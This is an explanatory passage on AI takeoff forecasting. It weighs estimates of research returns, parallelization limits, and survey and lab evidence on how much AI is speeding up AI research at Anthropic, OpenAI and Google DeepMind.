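Tadepalli argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that a software explosion needs two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. It also has to do those tasks with less compute, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips cannot run more AI researchers. For each kind of progress, he estimates the return as the number of doublings produced by one doubling of research effort, which he says has to exceed 1 in both cases for an explosion.

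The return for the range of tasks is about 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, which is the annual growth in efficiency (0.92) divided by the annual growth in research staff (0.86), both in natural logarithms. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns that this share should not be read as a probability because the inputs are too uncertain. The earlier estimates he lists for the return to software research range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. His model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so a bottleneck there would lower the share.

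Cunningham and colleagues are more skeptical that progress already sustains itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The return to research is about 1, and a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises their measure of ability by 6.5%. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each point on the index raised research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. If Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive in between, each point raised their productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%, which is below the threshold.

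Nine percent is below the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, and the fourfold gain is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out such an acceleration soon, because they think the value of a point is rising.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes a limit that would remain even with plenty of chips. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers need good ways to divide up work and combine what they learn. Better tools can raise that limit, but if they improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion comes later or not at all. Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve.

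### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's survey of its own staff. A 2026 METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4× to 2×. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When METR timed experienced open-source developers in 2025, those using AI worked more slowly but believed it had helped them.

Measures of activity show larger changes. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

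Research does not speed up in proportion to coding. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a research project's time, and choosing experiments and waiting for them takes the rest. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 8, or about 0.74, of its former time, a speedup of only 1.36×. Better research taste would help with the other 70%. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while the 2025 models did so 50% of the time.

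Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. If so, a spending plateau would have slowed its progress.

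The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements can both be true. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more research effort to keep progress steady, and AI may have been supplying that extra effort. A takeoff through software would require AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and the index would then start to rise more steeply.
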